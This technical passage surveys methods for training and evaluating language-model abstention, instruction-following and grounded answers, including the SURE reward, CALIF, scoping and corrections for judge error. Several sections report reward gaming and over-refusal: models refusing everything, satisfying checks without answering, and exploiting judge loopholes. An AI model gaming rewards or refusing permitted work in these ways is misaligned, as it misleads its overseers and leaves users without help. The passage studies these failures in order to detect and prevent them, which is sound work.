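Models trained to reason at length have an additional problem with missing information. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* found that they tended to notice a gap within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carry on. In a comparison experiment, 83 people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The paper proposes a reward called SURE, which deducts points for reasoning that continues after the model has noticed the gap:

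r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n

Here a is 1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that a judge model identifies as mentioning missing information. If the reasoning first mentions a missing weight in sentence 10 and continues to sentence 40, and the model then outputs a request for the weight, the reward is 0.625. If the reasoning had stopped at sentence 12, the reward would have been about 0.92. Nothing is deducted if no sentence mentions missing information.

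SURE was used to train three models of about 4 billion parameters and one of 8 billion on a mix of questions, 60% of which were unanswerable. It shortened the models' reasoning by 44% on average and improved abstention on underspecified tasks. On most AbstentionBench categories, the smaller models' recall rose from 0.69 to 0.77, with no loss of accuracy on answerable questions.

Yet rewarding correctness alone, regardless of length, raised recall further, to 0.85, while accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.69. Both rewards gave credit for justified abstentions, so the unanswerable questions in the mix probably account for most of the improvement. SURE's clearer advantage is that it saves computation and keeps answers accurate. A simple length penalty shortened the reasoning even more but lowered accuracy by nine points on average, compared with three for SURE.

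Prompting was again a strong baseline. The original Qwen3-4B reasoning model correctly abstained on 79.4% of one set of unanswerable questions when told that information might be missing. Training with SURE raised this to 83.4%, and the trained model wrongly abstained on 18.4% of answerable questions.

### Preference optimisation

Preference optimisation does not require generating or scoring new replies during training, so it takes less compute than PPO or GRPO. There is little evidence on how well it teaches small models to abstain, and SURE leaves DPO to future work. The most relevant result is still from Tülu 3, whose 8-billion-parameter model, after DPO, abstained more often when it should have. Tülu 3's preference data was general-purpose, so this is only indirect evidence about pairs written to teach abstention.

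DPO also handles costs differently. Suppose that a model cannot tell which of a group of dosing messages are answerable. In a share u of the training pairs, the better response is a clarifying question and the worse one is a dose, and in the rest the order is reversed. The loss is lowest when training has multiplied the model's original odds of asking by

(u/(1 − u))^(1/β),

where β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. With u at 0.6 and β at 0.1, the odds of asking rise about 58-fold. With u at 0.4, they fall by the same factor. The direction depends only on which kind of pair is more common. A developer who considers an invented dose much worse than a needless question cannot enter that judgment as a number, as in a reward, and would have to include more pairs that favour asking or give them more weight.

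### Signs of reward gaming

A model games a reward when training raises its score without producing the behaviour that the developer wanted. Refusing everything is the simplest case. If errors are penalised, the average score rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops answering, which looks like steady progress. From the first few steps, the developer should plot correct refusals, false refusals and coverage separately, because the collapse that Che and colleagues observed took only ten steps.

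Less obviously, the model may learn to refuse difficult questions instead of incomplete ones. To check for this, the developer can sample the original model's answers to a set of answerable questions and group the questions by how often it was right. If the trained model's false refusals are concentrated among the questions the original model often got wrong, it has probably learned to respond to difficulty. The developer can also test the trained model on very easy problems with one fact removed, since a model that has learned to detect missing information should refuse these too.

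Models can also learn to refuse without identifying what is missing. When *Abstain-R1* was trained with reinforcement learning alone, only about 13% of its correct refusals identified the problem. This can happen because a bare refusal still earns partial credit of 0.3. A lenient verifier would make it worse by accepting "some information is missing" for every question, so *Abstain-R1* uses a strict one. On 174 sampled replies to SUM problems, the strict verifier accepted only two that the stronger o4-mini rejected, but it rejected 94 that o4-mini accepted. This strictness makes the reward harder to game but also denies the model credit for many good replies.

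Developers can test a verifier by giving it an explanation that is correct for a different question. If it accepts a dog's weight as the missing fact in a problem about drying varnish, the model will eventually learn to exploit that weakness. It is safer to use a different judge for the final evaluation than for training, because the model may have adapted to the first judge's mistakes.

SURE also has a loophole. A model can reduce the deduction by stopping sooner or by mentioning the gap later, but only stopping sooner saves computation. The researchers therefore tracked the length of the reasoning and where the models first mentioned the gap. The reasoning got shorter, while the first mention stayed in about the same place or moved earlier, so the models had not exploited the loophole. However, the judge reads only the first 1,000 tokens, so a model that first mentioned the gap after that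 point would avoid the deduction entirely.

Automatic checks often cover only the final answer box. If the model calculated a dose for an assumed weight and then put "I don't know" in the box, it would receive credit for abstaining, even though the user might see the dose. Reading a few dozen complete replies from each saved version of the model, including the highest-scoring replies, is an easy way to find such cases.

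## Training exact instruction-following and answers limited to the evidence

A model that refuses when it should can still answer other requests badly. The dog's owner might ask for the dose as a single number and get a paragraph, or get the correct dose along with invented advice about when to give it. Training can target both faults by using the results of automated checks as rewards. A short program can check whether a reply has the requested form, and a second language model can check whether a source supports each claim.

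### Instructions that a program can check

A few lines of code can check whether a reply has at most three sentences, contains a required word or avoids a forbidden one. IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, became a standard test of whether models follow such instructions. It has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints drawn from 25 templates. By mid-2025 it was too easy, with some models of only 2 billion parameters scoring above 80%, according to Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*.

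Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 templates and not the general skill of following instructions. They built IFBench, which adds 58 new kinds of constraint to 300 prompts, such as writing two statements for every question. Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench.

They then attached constraints to ordinary requests and trained the model with GRPO, using the checking programs as rewards. The constraints came from IFEval and a new set of 29 called IFTrain, and none appeared in IFBench. For a version of Tülu 3 8B that had already been through preference optimisation, this training raised the IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and the IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6.

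Learning therefore carries over to unseen constraints, though the trained model still failed more than half of the IFBench prompts. The gains were uneven, with scores rising from 7 to 48.1 on word-choice constraints but only from 45.3 to 53.1 on counting constraints. A model can also struggle with a familiar constraint when the values are unfamiliar. When the maximum number of sentences ranged from 20 to 40 in training and from 1 to 20 in the test, the model did worse than one trained on the test's range. Training on a wider range than the test's worked as well or better, so a developer who expects limits of three to five sentences should train on many other limits too.

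In a separate comparison on identical prompts, GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, beat DPO by ten points on IFEval (89.7 against 79.7) but by only 1.3 on IFBench (30.6 against 29.3). Its advantage was mostly on constraints the model had been trained on.

### Passing the check without doing the task

These programs check the form of a reply but not whether it answers the request. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a trained model was given a maths problem about pricing flowers and told to use certain keywords and write at least 972 words. It repeated the keywords and never attempted the problem. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the trained Tülu model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

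Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured this loss across five set-ups with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Training on the checks alone raised the average IFBench score from 27.0 to 44.9, while a judge's rating of how well the replies answered the underlying request fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Large models also pass checks without answering the request. When asked to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed the check.

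Their remedy, CALIF, estimates whether a reply still answers the request. It hides the constraints and computes the average log probability per token that the starting model assigns to the reply. The scores of two replies from the starting model set the limits. The reply written with the constraints sets the lower limit, and the reply written without them sets the upper limit. A reply that falls between the limits and meets at least one constraint gets a bonus of 0.1 added to the checker's score. A reply below the lower limit gets only the checker's score. A reply above the upper limit gets no reward, because repetitive text can be very probable without being good.

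CALIF raised the average IFBench score to 34.6, achieving a little over two fifths of the gain from training on the checks alone, while measured quality stayed at 4.6. Pyatkin and colleagues had tried adding a general reward model, which restored the AlpacaEval score to 31.6 but left IFBench at 30. They call the loss in instruction-following slight, but it was about three quarters of the improvement on unseen constraints. These results came after 1,100 training steps, and a longer run might have recovered some of that improvement.

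Other researchers include the reply's content in the reward. *VerIF* (2025) combines code for the checkable constraints with a language model that judges content and style, and removing the judge lowered its IFEval score from 84.5 to 74.7. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) ask for a document with an outline and attach constraints to individual sections, including what each section must discuss. Headings and structure account for only 10% of the score. They report that training on IFTrain barely improved results on their benchmark and often led to reward hacking. Their judge agrees only partly with human annotators, with an F1 of 0.73.

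Weaker models also have trouble following many instructions at once. On the LIFT documents with outlines, GPT-5 nano averaged 0.59 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96. Adding constraints to other sections lowered GPT-5 nano's score on an unchanged section by 5.5% per step, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.5. A small model's system prompt should probably contain few rules besides those on when to refuse.

Training on exact instructions can also work against abstention. Suppose the owner writes "How much should I give her? Reply with one number" and leaves out the weight. A format check would accept any number but reject the reply "How much does she weigh?" If the training data includes such prompts, the reward teaches the model to invent a dose. The developer has to specify that abstaining when a necessary fact is missing takes priority over following a format instruction, and for those prompts has to check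 the form of the abstention instead of the requested format.

### Constrained decoding

Software can also enforce structure while the model is writing. Before each token, a constrained decoder finds which tokens could still lead to a valid output under a grammar or schema. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the probabilities of the valid ones. If the schema requires an object with a numeric field called "dose_mg", the reply will have that field with a number in it, provided the software is correct and the reply doesn't hit its length limit. The model needs no training for this, and the format rewards in *Abstain-R1* and RSRR become less necessary.

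The number can still be wrong, because "dose_mg: 50" and "dose_mg: 500" are both valid under the schema. A schema that requires a quotation from the source doesn't stop the model from making one up, unless the software also restricts the field to text that occurs in the source.

A badly designed schema can cause speculation. If the only field is a number, the decoder removes every token that could start a refusal, and a model that would have asked for the weight has to produce a dose. Allowing an empty value may not be enough. Suppose that, before masking, the model assigns a probability of 0.79 to starting with a question, 0.20 to a dose and 0.01 to the empty value. Once the decoder excludes the question, the probability of a dose rises to 0.20/0.21, or about 95%. The schema should therefore include an explicit option such as "needs information", with a field for what is missing, and the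 refusal examples in the training data should use the same schema.

Strict formats may also make answers worse. Pyatkin and colleagues cite 2024 work by Tam and colleagues in which models reasoned less well when they had to follow a format. A common workaround is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final part of its response.

### Keeping to an assigned subject

A veterinary service may also want its model to decline requests for poems or tax advice. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, define this task, which they call scoping, as a function from the set of possible requests Q to the set of ordinary responses R plus a rejection symbol ⊥:

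f(q) is in R if q is relevant, and f(q) = ⊥ if q is irrelevant.

The model must also continue to respond well to relevant requests. Under this definition, the dosing message without a weight is relevant, and a clarifying question is one of the ordinary responses. A scoped model can therefore reject every request for a poem and still invent doses.

Yunis and colleagues compared six methods on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The simplest was a system prompt naming the permitted subjects, which the other five methods also used. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to respond to irrelevant requests with "I cannot answer that." DPO trained it to prefer that sentence to a real answer for irrelevant requests, and the reverse for relevant ones. The fourth method used a probe on the model's activations to determine whether to pass a request on to the model. The fifth, Circuit Breakers, came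 from research on harmful requests. It trains the model to keep its activations on relevant requests close to their original values and to make those on irrelevant requests at right angles to their original values, which disrupts generation. The sixth method applied Circuit Breakers after supervised fine-tuning.

The table gives the results for Mistral 7B with six permitted kinds of task, including sentiment analysis and summarisation.

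| Method | Relevant requests wrongly rejected | Irrelevant requests rejected, tasks seen in training | Irrelevant requests rejected, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| DPO | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

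Supervised fine-tuning almost eliminated mistakes on familiar tasks, but it rejected fewer irrelevant requests than the prompt alone when the tasks were new. When only maths and programming were permitted, the fine-tuned model rejected 99% of familiar irrelevant requests and 52% of unseen ones. Its irrelevant training examples covered several kinds of task, so a developer who trains on only poems and tax questions will probably get worse results. Yunis and colleagues found that more varied examples helped fine-tuning considerably, and they recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe. However, the probe did poorly on their smallest models, and Circuit Breakers were hard to tune.

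In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) tested 20 open models, ranging from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, in 21 roles assigned by prompt alone, such as a bank helper or a medical appointment scheduler. Each role's system prompt listed what the assistant could and couldn't do and included a sentence for declining. The relevant questions were specific to the role, and the off-topic ones came from MMLU. The researchers then used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite the off-topic questions so that they looked like work for the role. For example, a request to write "8 and 2 over 4" as an improper fraction became a compliance audit of "Ms. Johnson's mixed-number transaction".

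| Model, English requests | Relevant accepted | Off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 73.8% | 36.7% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 81.6% | 18.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.5% | 59.6% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 89.0% | 92.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.5% | 99.0% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 98.3% | 47.7% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% |
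| Ministral 8B | 75.0% | 70.1% | 6.0% |
| Phi-4-mini 4B | 67.2% | 35.1% | 41.0% |

Llama 3.1 8B accepted nearly every relevant question, but it also answered three quarters of the undisguised off-topic ones, despite a system prompt that forbade it. The disguised questions in the last column are a harsher test than ordinary use, because Llama 3.3 70B was instructed to rewrite them so that they forbade the assistant to refuse. The middle column is closer to what happens when a user wanders off the subject.

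Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models easier to lead off topic. At most sizes, Qwen3 models refused fewer undisguised off-topic questions when they reasoned first. They refused more at 4 and 30 billion parameters, the two sizes for which the researchers used a separately released reasoning model. The difference may have more to do with how Alibaba trained each model than with reasoning itself.

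Reminding the model of the rule after the user's message helped some larger models. A line telling the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt raised Qwen3 30B's refusals of disguised questions from 24% to 97% without reducing its acceptance of relevant ones. But the same line cut Gemma 3 27B's acceptance of relevant questions from 74% to 37%. Lei and colleagues did not test it on any open model below 15 billion parameters.

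The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 4B with LoRA on 2,000 questions from ten roles. Half the questions were off-topic, with a refusal as the target, yet the model's refusals of undisguised off-topic questions fell from 59.6% to 2.9%. Poor generalisation to new roles might explain a lack of improvement, but it hardly explains a drop this large, and the paper doesn't identify the cause. Yunis and colleagues got much better results on familiar tasks. The contrast is a strong reason to test a fine-tuned model on roles and subjects outside its training data before replacing a prompt with it.

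### Checking an answer claim by claim

An answer that stays on the subject can still add things its source doesn't say. To detect this, researchers usually have a language model check the answer in steps:

1. Split the answer into separate claims.
2. Search the source for a passage that supports each claim, and quote it.
3. Label each claim supported, unsupported or contradicted. Greetings and questions need no support.
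4. Combine the labels into a score.

Suppose the vet's note reads "Bella, 10 kg. Prednisone 5 mg/kg, with food", and the model writes that Bella weighs 10 kilograms and should take her dose with food in the morning. The note supports the weight and the food, but not the morning. The answer scores 0.67 if the score is the share of claims supported (two of three), and 0 if a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer.

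Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used the stricter version to train Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B. The reward for a long answer was

claim score − 0.2 × format penalty − 0.2 × thinness penalty.

The claim score is 1 if the judge, a 120-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, finds support for everything in the answer, and 0 otherwise. The format penalty is 1 for garbled or repetitive text. The thinness penalty is 0 for a rich answer, 0.5 for one with some extra detail and 1 for a bare one. Some training questions came with a long web text. For others, only the judge was given reference documents, so the model had to rely on its memory.

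Under its instructions, the judge must call a statement unsupported unless a quotation clearly establishes it. A judge that follows this literally could reject "50 milligrams", the correct product of 10 and 5, because that figure doesn't appear in the vet's note. If the specification allows inferences from visible premises, the judge must allow them too. The judge also checks whether the note supports a statement, not whether the statement is true, so a model that repeats an error in the note gets full marks.

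For short answers, Wang and colleagues set the reward at 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so refusing had the higher expected reward only when the model had less than a 10% chance of being right. On TriviaQA, whose training questions they had used to train the model, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and its correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. Its refusals of unanswerable maths problems rose from 5.5% to 74.2%, but they tested only unanswerable problems in that set, so the result doesn't show how often the model refuses answerable ones.

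### Accuracy bought with shorter answers

The all-or-nothing claim score favours short answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with 15 claims passes 46% of the time and one with four passes 81%. Cutting the answer from 15 claims to four therefore raises the average score by 0.35 before the thinness penalty, which subtracts at most 0.2. Errors in real answers tend to cluster, so the numbers will differ, but the incentive to write short answers remains.

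The trained models did write less. Multiplying the published number of claims per answer by the share that were correct gives the change for Qwen3-4B:

| Test | Correct claims per answer | Incorrect or unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text (FACTS Grounding) | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| Biographies from memory (FactScore) | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Long factual answers from memory (LongFact) | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

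On FactScore, where the original model was wrong most of the time, training improved both columns. When given a source text, the model dropped about three correct claims for each incorrect one it removed. That tradeoff may suit a drug leaflet but not a summary whose reader needs the detail.

Wang and colleagues also report the share of answers with no unsupported claims, which rose from 5% to 44% on FactScore. But they count a refusal as fully accurate because it contains no claims, and the trained model refused about 30% of these questions. Refusals could therefore account for most of the rise.

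They tried two other ways to keep answers informative. One gave a reward when a judge rated the new answer more informative than the original model's, but the judge kept choosing the short, accurate answers, and the number of claims hardly changed. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. This made answers longer and gave the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared.

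### A refusal tied to one line of the prompt

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the trained model would refuse without being told to. They fine-tuned a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" if the question was unanswerable. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell to zero.

The model had learned to refuse only when an instruction in the prompt cued it to, surprisingly, since half of its training had taken place without that instruction. The paper doesn't name the model or the test set for this experiment, and it doesn't report the score with the instruction present or how many of the prompts without it were unanswerable. This result isn't enough to conclude that every trained refusal depends on a cue.

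Reinforcement learning could plausibly explain this, though, if the fine-tuning used it like the rest of the paper did. It can't reinforce refusals that a model almost never produces, as with Granite 3.3 2B. Suppose the starting model says "I don't know" to an unanswerable question 20% of the time with the instruction and 0.1% of the time without it. A group of eight replies would then contain at least one refusal 83% of the time with the instruction and 0.8% without. Nearly all the learning about refusal would happen on prompts that contain the instruction, so the model would get almost no training to refuse without it. If this is right, supervised examples of refusals without the instruction, given before reinforcement learning, should help, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

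Other work suggests that training can partly replace an instruction. *DIAL* (2026) trained models to follow formatting instructions even when the prompt omitted them. Training raised IFEval accuracy without the instructions from about 10% to between 43% and 55%, more than half of the gain from including them in the prompt. One of the models had 1.2 billion parameters. The instruction types had appeared in training, however, and applying a format to every answer is easier than refusing only certain questions.

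Many of the good results on abstention are for a trained model together with its prompt, so they don't show how the model would behave without the prompt. Song and colleagues told the model in every training problem that it could say "I don't know", and Yunis and colleagues kept the scoping prompt in both training and testing.

Wang and colleagues advise developers to put the refusal instruction in the system prompt. This takes almost no effort, and their result is a strong reason to do it, but the instruction is not enough by itself. Software may cut it from a long conversation to save space, and another team may load the same weights with its own prompt. No one could detect the omission from the model's replies, because an invented dose looks much like a calculated one. The instruction may also fail when it is present, as the explicit rules in *OffTopicEval* did with Llama 3.1 8B.

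A developer can limit the first risk by having the serving software add the line to every request, so that users and other programs don't have to. The developer should also test the model on the same answerable and unanswerable questions with and without the line. If correct refusals disappear without it, anyone who receives the weights also needs the line and a warning that the refusals depend on it.

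## Measuring refusals

To compare a model with and without a line in its prompt, or before and after training, a developer first has to sort its replies. The table sorts them by whether the request was answerable and what the model did. The counts are what the published rates for *Abstain-R1*, the 3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, would give for 1,000 answerable and 1,000 unanswerable requests.

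| Request | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 572 | 224 | 204 |
| Unanswerable | Not possible | 319 | 681 |

Any definite answer to an unanswerable request counts as wrong, and a clarifying question counts as an abstention. Ambiguous requests that the specification says to query belong in the second row. Four measures follow from the counts:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
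|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal rate | 681 / (319 + 681) | 68.1% |
| False refusal rate | 204 / (572 + 224 + 204) | 20.4% |
| Coverage | (572 + 224 + 319) / 2,000 | 55.8% |
| Selective risk | (224 + 319) / (572 + 224 + 319) | 48.7% |

Researchers use other names for these measures. Itai and colleagues call the first two the abstention rate and the over-abstention rate. AbstentionBench uses "recall" to mean the correct refusal rate. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a test of abstention in Arctic science, instead calculates recall by dividing correct abstentions by the total of correct abstentions and all wrong answers, including wrong answers to answerable questions. That formula gives the model in the table a recall of 55.6%, so recall figures from different papers may not be comparable.

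Each measure is easy to game when used alone. A model that refuses everything has a correct refusal rate of 100%, but it also has a false refusal rate of 100% and zero coverage. Its selective risk is undefined because it gave no answers. A model that never refuses has a false refusal rate of 0% and full coverage. A model that answers one easy question correctly and refuses the rest has a selective risk of zero.

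The two refusal rates are harder to game together than separately, because refusing more requests at random raises both equally. The gap between them is therefore a useful quick check. It was −9.4 points for the original model and 47.7 points for the trained model.

Selective risk needs a similar check, because a model can lower it by refusing anything that looks slightly difficult. *I-CALM* (2026) asks the model for its best guess after each abstention to see whether it would have been wrong. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 answerable questions right if it answered them all, but it refuses 30. If 24 of its 30 guesses are wrong, it refused 24 of the 40 questions it would have got wrong (60%) and 6 of the 60 it would have got right (10%). Refusing at random would make both figures about 30%. This check works only for questions that have an answer.

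### The effect of the test mix

Tests of abstention often contain about as many unanswerable requests as answerable ones, but a real service may receive far fewer. If a share u of requests is unanswerable, R is the correct refusal rate and F is the false refusal rate, the share of refusals that are right is

uR / (uR + (1 − u)F).

The table applies this to the same model, with R at 68.1% and F at 20.4%.

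| Unanswerable requests | Rightly refused, per 100 requests | Wrongly refused, per 100 requests | Refusals that are right | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34.1 | 10.2 | 77% | 49% |
| 25% | 17.0 | 15.3 | 53% | 37% |
| 10% | 6.8 | 18.4 | 27% | 31% |
| 2% | 1.4 | 20.0 | 6% | 29% |

When half the test requests are unanswerable, about three quarters of the model's refusals are right. When one request in ten is unanswerable, nearly three quarters of the same model's refusals are wrong. Most of its refusals are wrong whenever fewer than about 23% of requests are unanswerable. Selective risk falls as unanswerable requests become rarer, because the model has fewer of them to answer by mistake.

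False refusals therefore matter more in use than in most published tests. If a tenth of requests were unanswerable, this model's false refusal rate would have to fall from 20.4% to about 0.8% for nine in ten of its refusals to be right. The high precision that Kirichenko and colleagues found on most of their datasets would also fall if unanswerable questions were rarer.

A developer can label a few hundred real requests to estimate the share that are unanswerable, then recalculate the table using that share. This assumes that real requests of each kind are about as hard to recognise as those in the test. Published results should include both refusal rates, because a reader cannot adjust a combined score, such as F1, to a different mix of requests.

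### Scoring the reason for a refusal

If a dog's owner asks for a dose without giving the dog's weight and the model replies "I can't give medical advice", a test that scores only whether the model refuses would count the reply as correct. But the owner doesn't learn what to add, and the model might refuse just as readily if the weight were there. A test that also scores the reason would fail this reply and pass "I need her weight to work out the dose."

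*Abstain-R1* reports a combined score that requires both a refusal and the right reason. The trained model scored 55.1%, and 80.9% of its refusals gave the right reason. DeepSeek-R1 refused less often but gave the right reason in 89.1% of its refusals. The untrained Qwen2.5 7B refused 47.2% of the unanswerable questions but scored only 2.3% because it almost never gave the right reason.

The test format probably explains part of Qwen's low score. With five examples in the prompt, it refused about as often as before, 45.9% of the time, but its combined score rose to 36.7%. It could evidently identify many of the problems once the examples showed what kind of explanation the test required. A fair test has to tell every model to give a reason.

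To score reasons, the test's author writes down what is missing from each request before seeing any replies. A labeller or automatic judge then marks the reason in each refusal as right, wrong or absent. Some requests have more than one valid reason. If a message gives neither a dog's weight nor the strength of its tablets, either omission could be a valid reason, so the author should list both.

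The test should also check for abstentions in unexpected wording. *Abstain-R1* counts a false refusal only if the model puts "I don't know" in the answer box. If a model answered "more information needed" to an answerable question, it would be marked wrong rather than counted as refusing, so its measured false refusal rate would be too low.

### How a judge's mistakes change the result

Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. They tested it on about 150 replies, so that figure is uncertain by about five points either way.

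The effect on a result depends on which mistakes the judge makes. Sensitivity is the share of true abstentions that it recognises, which was 83% here. Specificity is the share of other replies that it correctly labels as not abstaining. The paper doesn't report this, but the published accuracy and precision imply about 91%. If a model truly abstains at a rate θ, the judge will on average report

0.83θ + 0.09(1 − θ) = 0.09 + 0.74θ.

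If the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on both models, an improvement in the true rate from 60% to 65% would therefore appear as a change from 53.4% to 57.1%, which understates the gain by about a quarter.

A more serious problem is that a judge may detect one model's abstentions more reliably than another's. Suppose the original and trained models each actually abstain on 60% of requests. The original hedges in many different ways, and the judge detects 83% of its abstentions. The trained model always begins its abstentions with "I don't know", and the judge detects 98% of them. If specificity is 91% for both, the measured abstention rate is 53.4% for the original and 62.4% for the trained model. The nine-point difference arises only because training made abstentions easier to detect.

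Two judges with the same accuracy can also report different abstention rates. Llama 3.3 70B matched the 8B judge's 88% accuracy, but it recognised fewer abstentions and mistook fewer answers for abstentions. If a model abstained half the time, the published figures imply that the 8B judge would report 46% and the 70B judge 39%.

Kirichenko and colleagues' judge prompt includes a label for whether the question calls for abstention, with a warning that the label may be wrong. If the label influences the judge, the judge will report too many correct refusals and too few false ones. A developer should leave the label out and measure the judge's mistakes separately on answerable and unanswerable requests.

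### Correcting for the judge with hand labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. People label a sample of the replies to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If the judge reports an abstention rate q on the full test, the corrected rate is

(q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

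For the original model in the example, this gives (0.534 + 0.91 − 1) / 0.74 = 0.60, the true rate.

Labeling replies from only the original model and using the same correction for both models can make the comparison worse. In the example, this would give the trained model a rate of 72% and increase the false gain from nine points to 12, because the formula divides the mismatch by 0.74. A weaker judge has a smaller divisor, which inflates the mismatch more.

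This has happened with real models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions and found that using the same correction for both models could favour the wrong one with high confidence. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) examined judges of coding agents, whose work can be checked by running tests. Correcting a new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Judging coding agents differs from judging short refusals, but both studies support labelling replies from each model separately.

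Separate labels remove this bias but leave a wide margin of error. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% interval of about ±8 points around a rate of 60% for a judge like the one above, with 1,000 judged replies and 200 hand labels split evenly between abstentions and other replies. With 48 labels, the interval is about ±14 points. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) also concludes that 48 labels per version are too few for a precise corrected result. A claimed gain of three or four points would be well within either margin.

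The 200 hand labels alone would give a slightly narrower interval, about ±7 points, if they came from a random sample. The correction is worthwhile when the judge is more accurate or labels are very scarce. When comparing two models, it may be simpler to skip the correction and label both models' replies to the same requests. If the models behave differently on 15% of 400 requests and the trained one is five points better, the margin of error on that difference is about ±4 points. The labellers should see the replies in random order and not know which model wrote each one.

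Prediction-powered inference can still make use of the judge. It starts from the hand-labelled rate and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the other replies. In Fiedler's simulations, a version of this method stayed reliable when the shared correction failed. But the benefit may be small. In Li's comparisons with 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge narrowed the interval by only 5%.

### When the reply is neither an answer nor a refusal

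Narrow training can also produce replies that fit none of the cells in the outcome table. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 harmful requests. Models trained on multiple-choice science questions, for which the correct output was a single letter, often replied to the harmful requests with a single letter too.

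Llama Guard, an automatic safety judge from Meta, classed many of these letters as unsafe. The measured rate of harmful replies rose from 27.0% before training to 48.7% afterwards for the version of Qwen3-4B that did best on the science questions. Because a letter is harmless, Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute these results to a loss of ability that the judge misclassified as a loss of safety. A judge of abstention could make the opposite mistake and count a meaningless reply as a refusal because it contains no answer.

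Their conclusions also depended on the evaluator. They compared Llama Guard with a second judge that checked only whether the model had complied with the request. For models trained on general instructions, which were less likely to give incoherent replies, the compliance rate was usually higher than the harmfulness rate, because a model can respond safely without refusing. For Llama 3.2 1B, the two rates often moved in opposite directions as training continued.

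The choice of benchmark had a similar effect. After training on school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B seemed much safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Abstention results also vary by benchmark. The original model in *Abstain-R1* refused 9.4% of the unanswerable questions in Abstain-Test, 30.0% in Abstain-QA and 82.3% in SelfAware. Training raised these rates by 58.7, 10.1 and 9.1 percentage points, so the gain on Abstain-Test was about six times the gain on SelfAware.

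Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under another language model, alongside safety results. High perplexity can reveal garbled replies. It is less useful for short replies, because one like "50 mg" may score as improbable without context. It can also miss endless repetition, which may score as probable. Adding a "neither" column to the outcome table and reading a sample of replies from each model would catch more of these problems.

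### What a fair test compares

A trained model's refusal rates mean little unless they are compared with what a simpler method would have achieved. The most important comparison is with the same model before refusal training, given a prompt that explains when to abstain, shows a few examples and specifies the same format. The developer should spend as much effort on this prompt as on the trained model's prompt.

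The comparison should also include a larger model with a good prompt. In *Abstain-R1*, Qwen2.5 32B with five examples in its prompt refused 66.2% of unanswerable questions, compared with 68.1% for the trained 3-billion-parameter model. But the larger model wrongly refused fewer answerable questions (15.0% against 20.4%) and identified the problem more often (60.1% against 55.1%). The case for training the smaller model therefore depends partly on what it costs to run a model ten times its size.

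Another option is to put a small classifier in front of the untrained model. The classifier estimates the chance that each request is answerable and passes on only those that score above a threshold. Wen and colleagues describe earlier work that predicted whether a question was ambiguous before answering it. The developer can train the classifier on the same examples as the language model, then set its threshold on separate data so that it wrongly refuses 20.4% of answerable requests. If it also refuses about 68% of unanswerable ones, fine-tuning has not improved the decision to refuse. Fine-tuning may still have taught the model to explain why it refuses, which a simple classifier cannot do.

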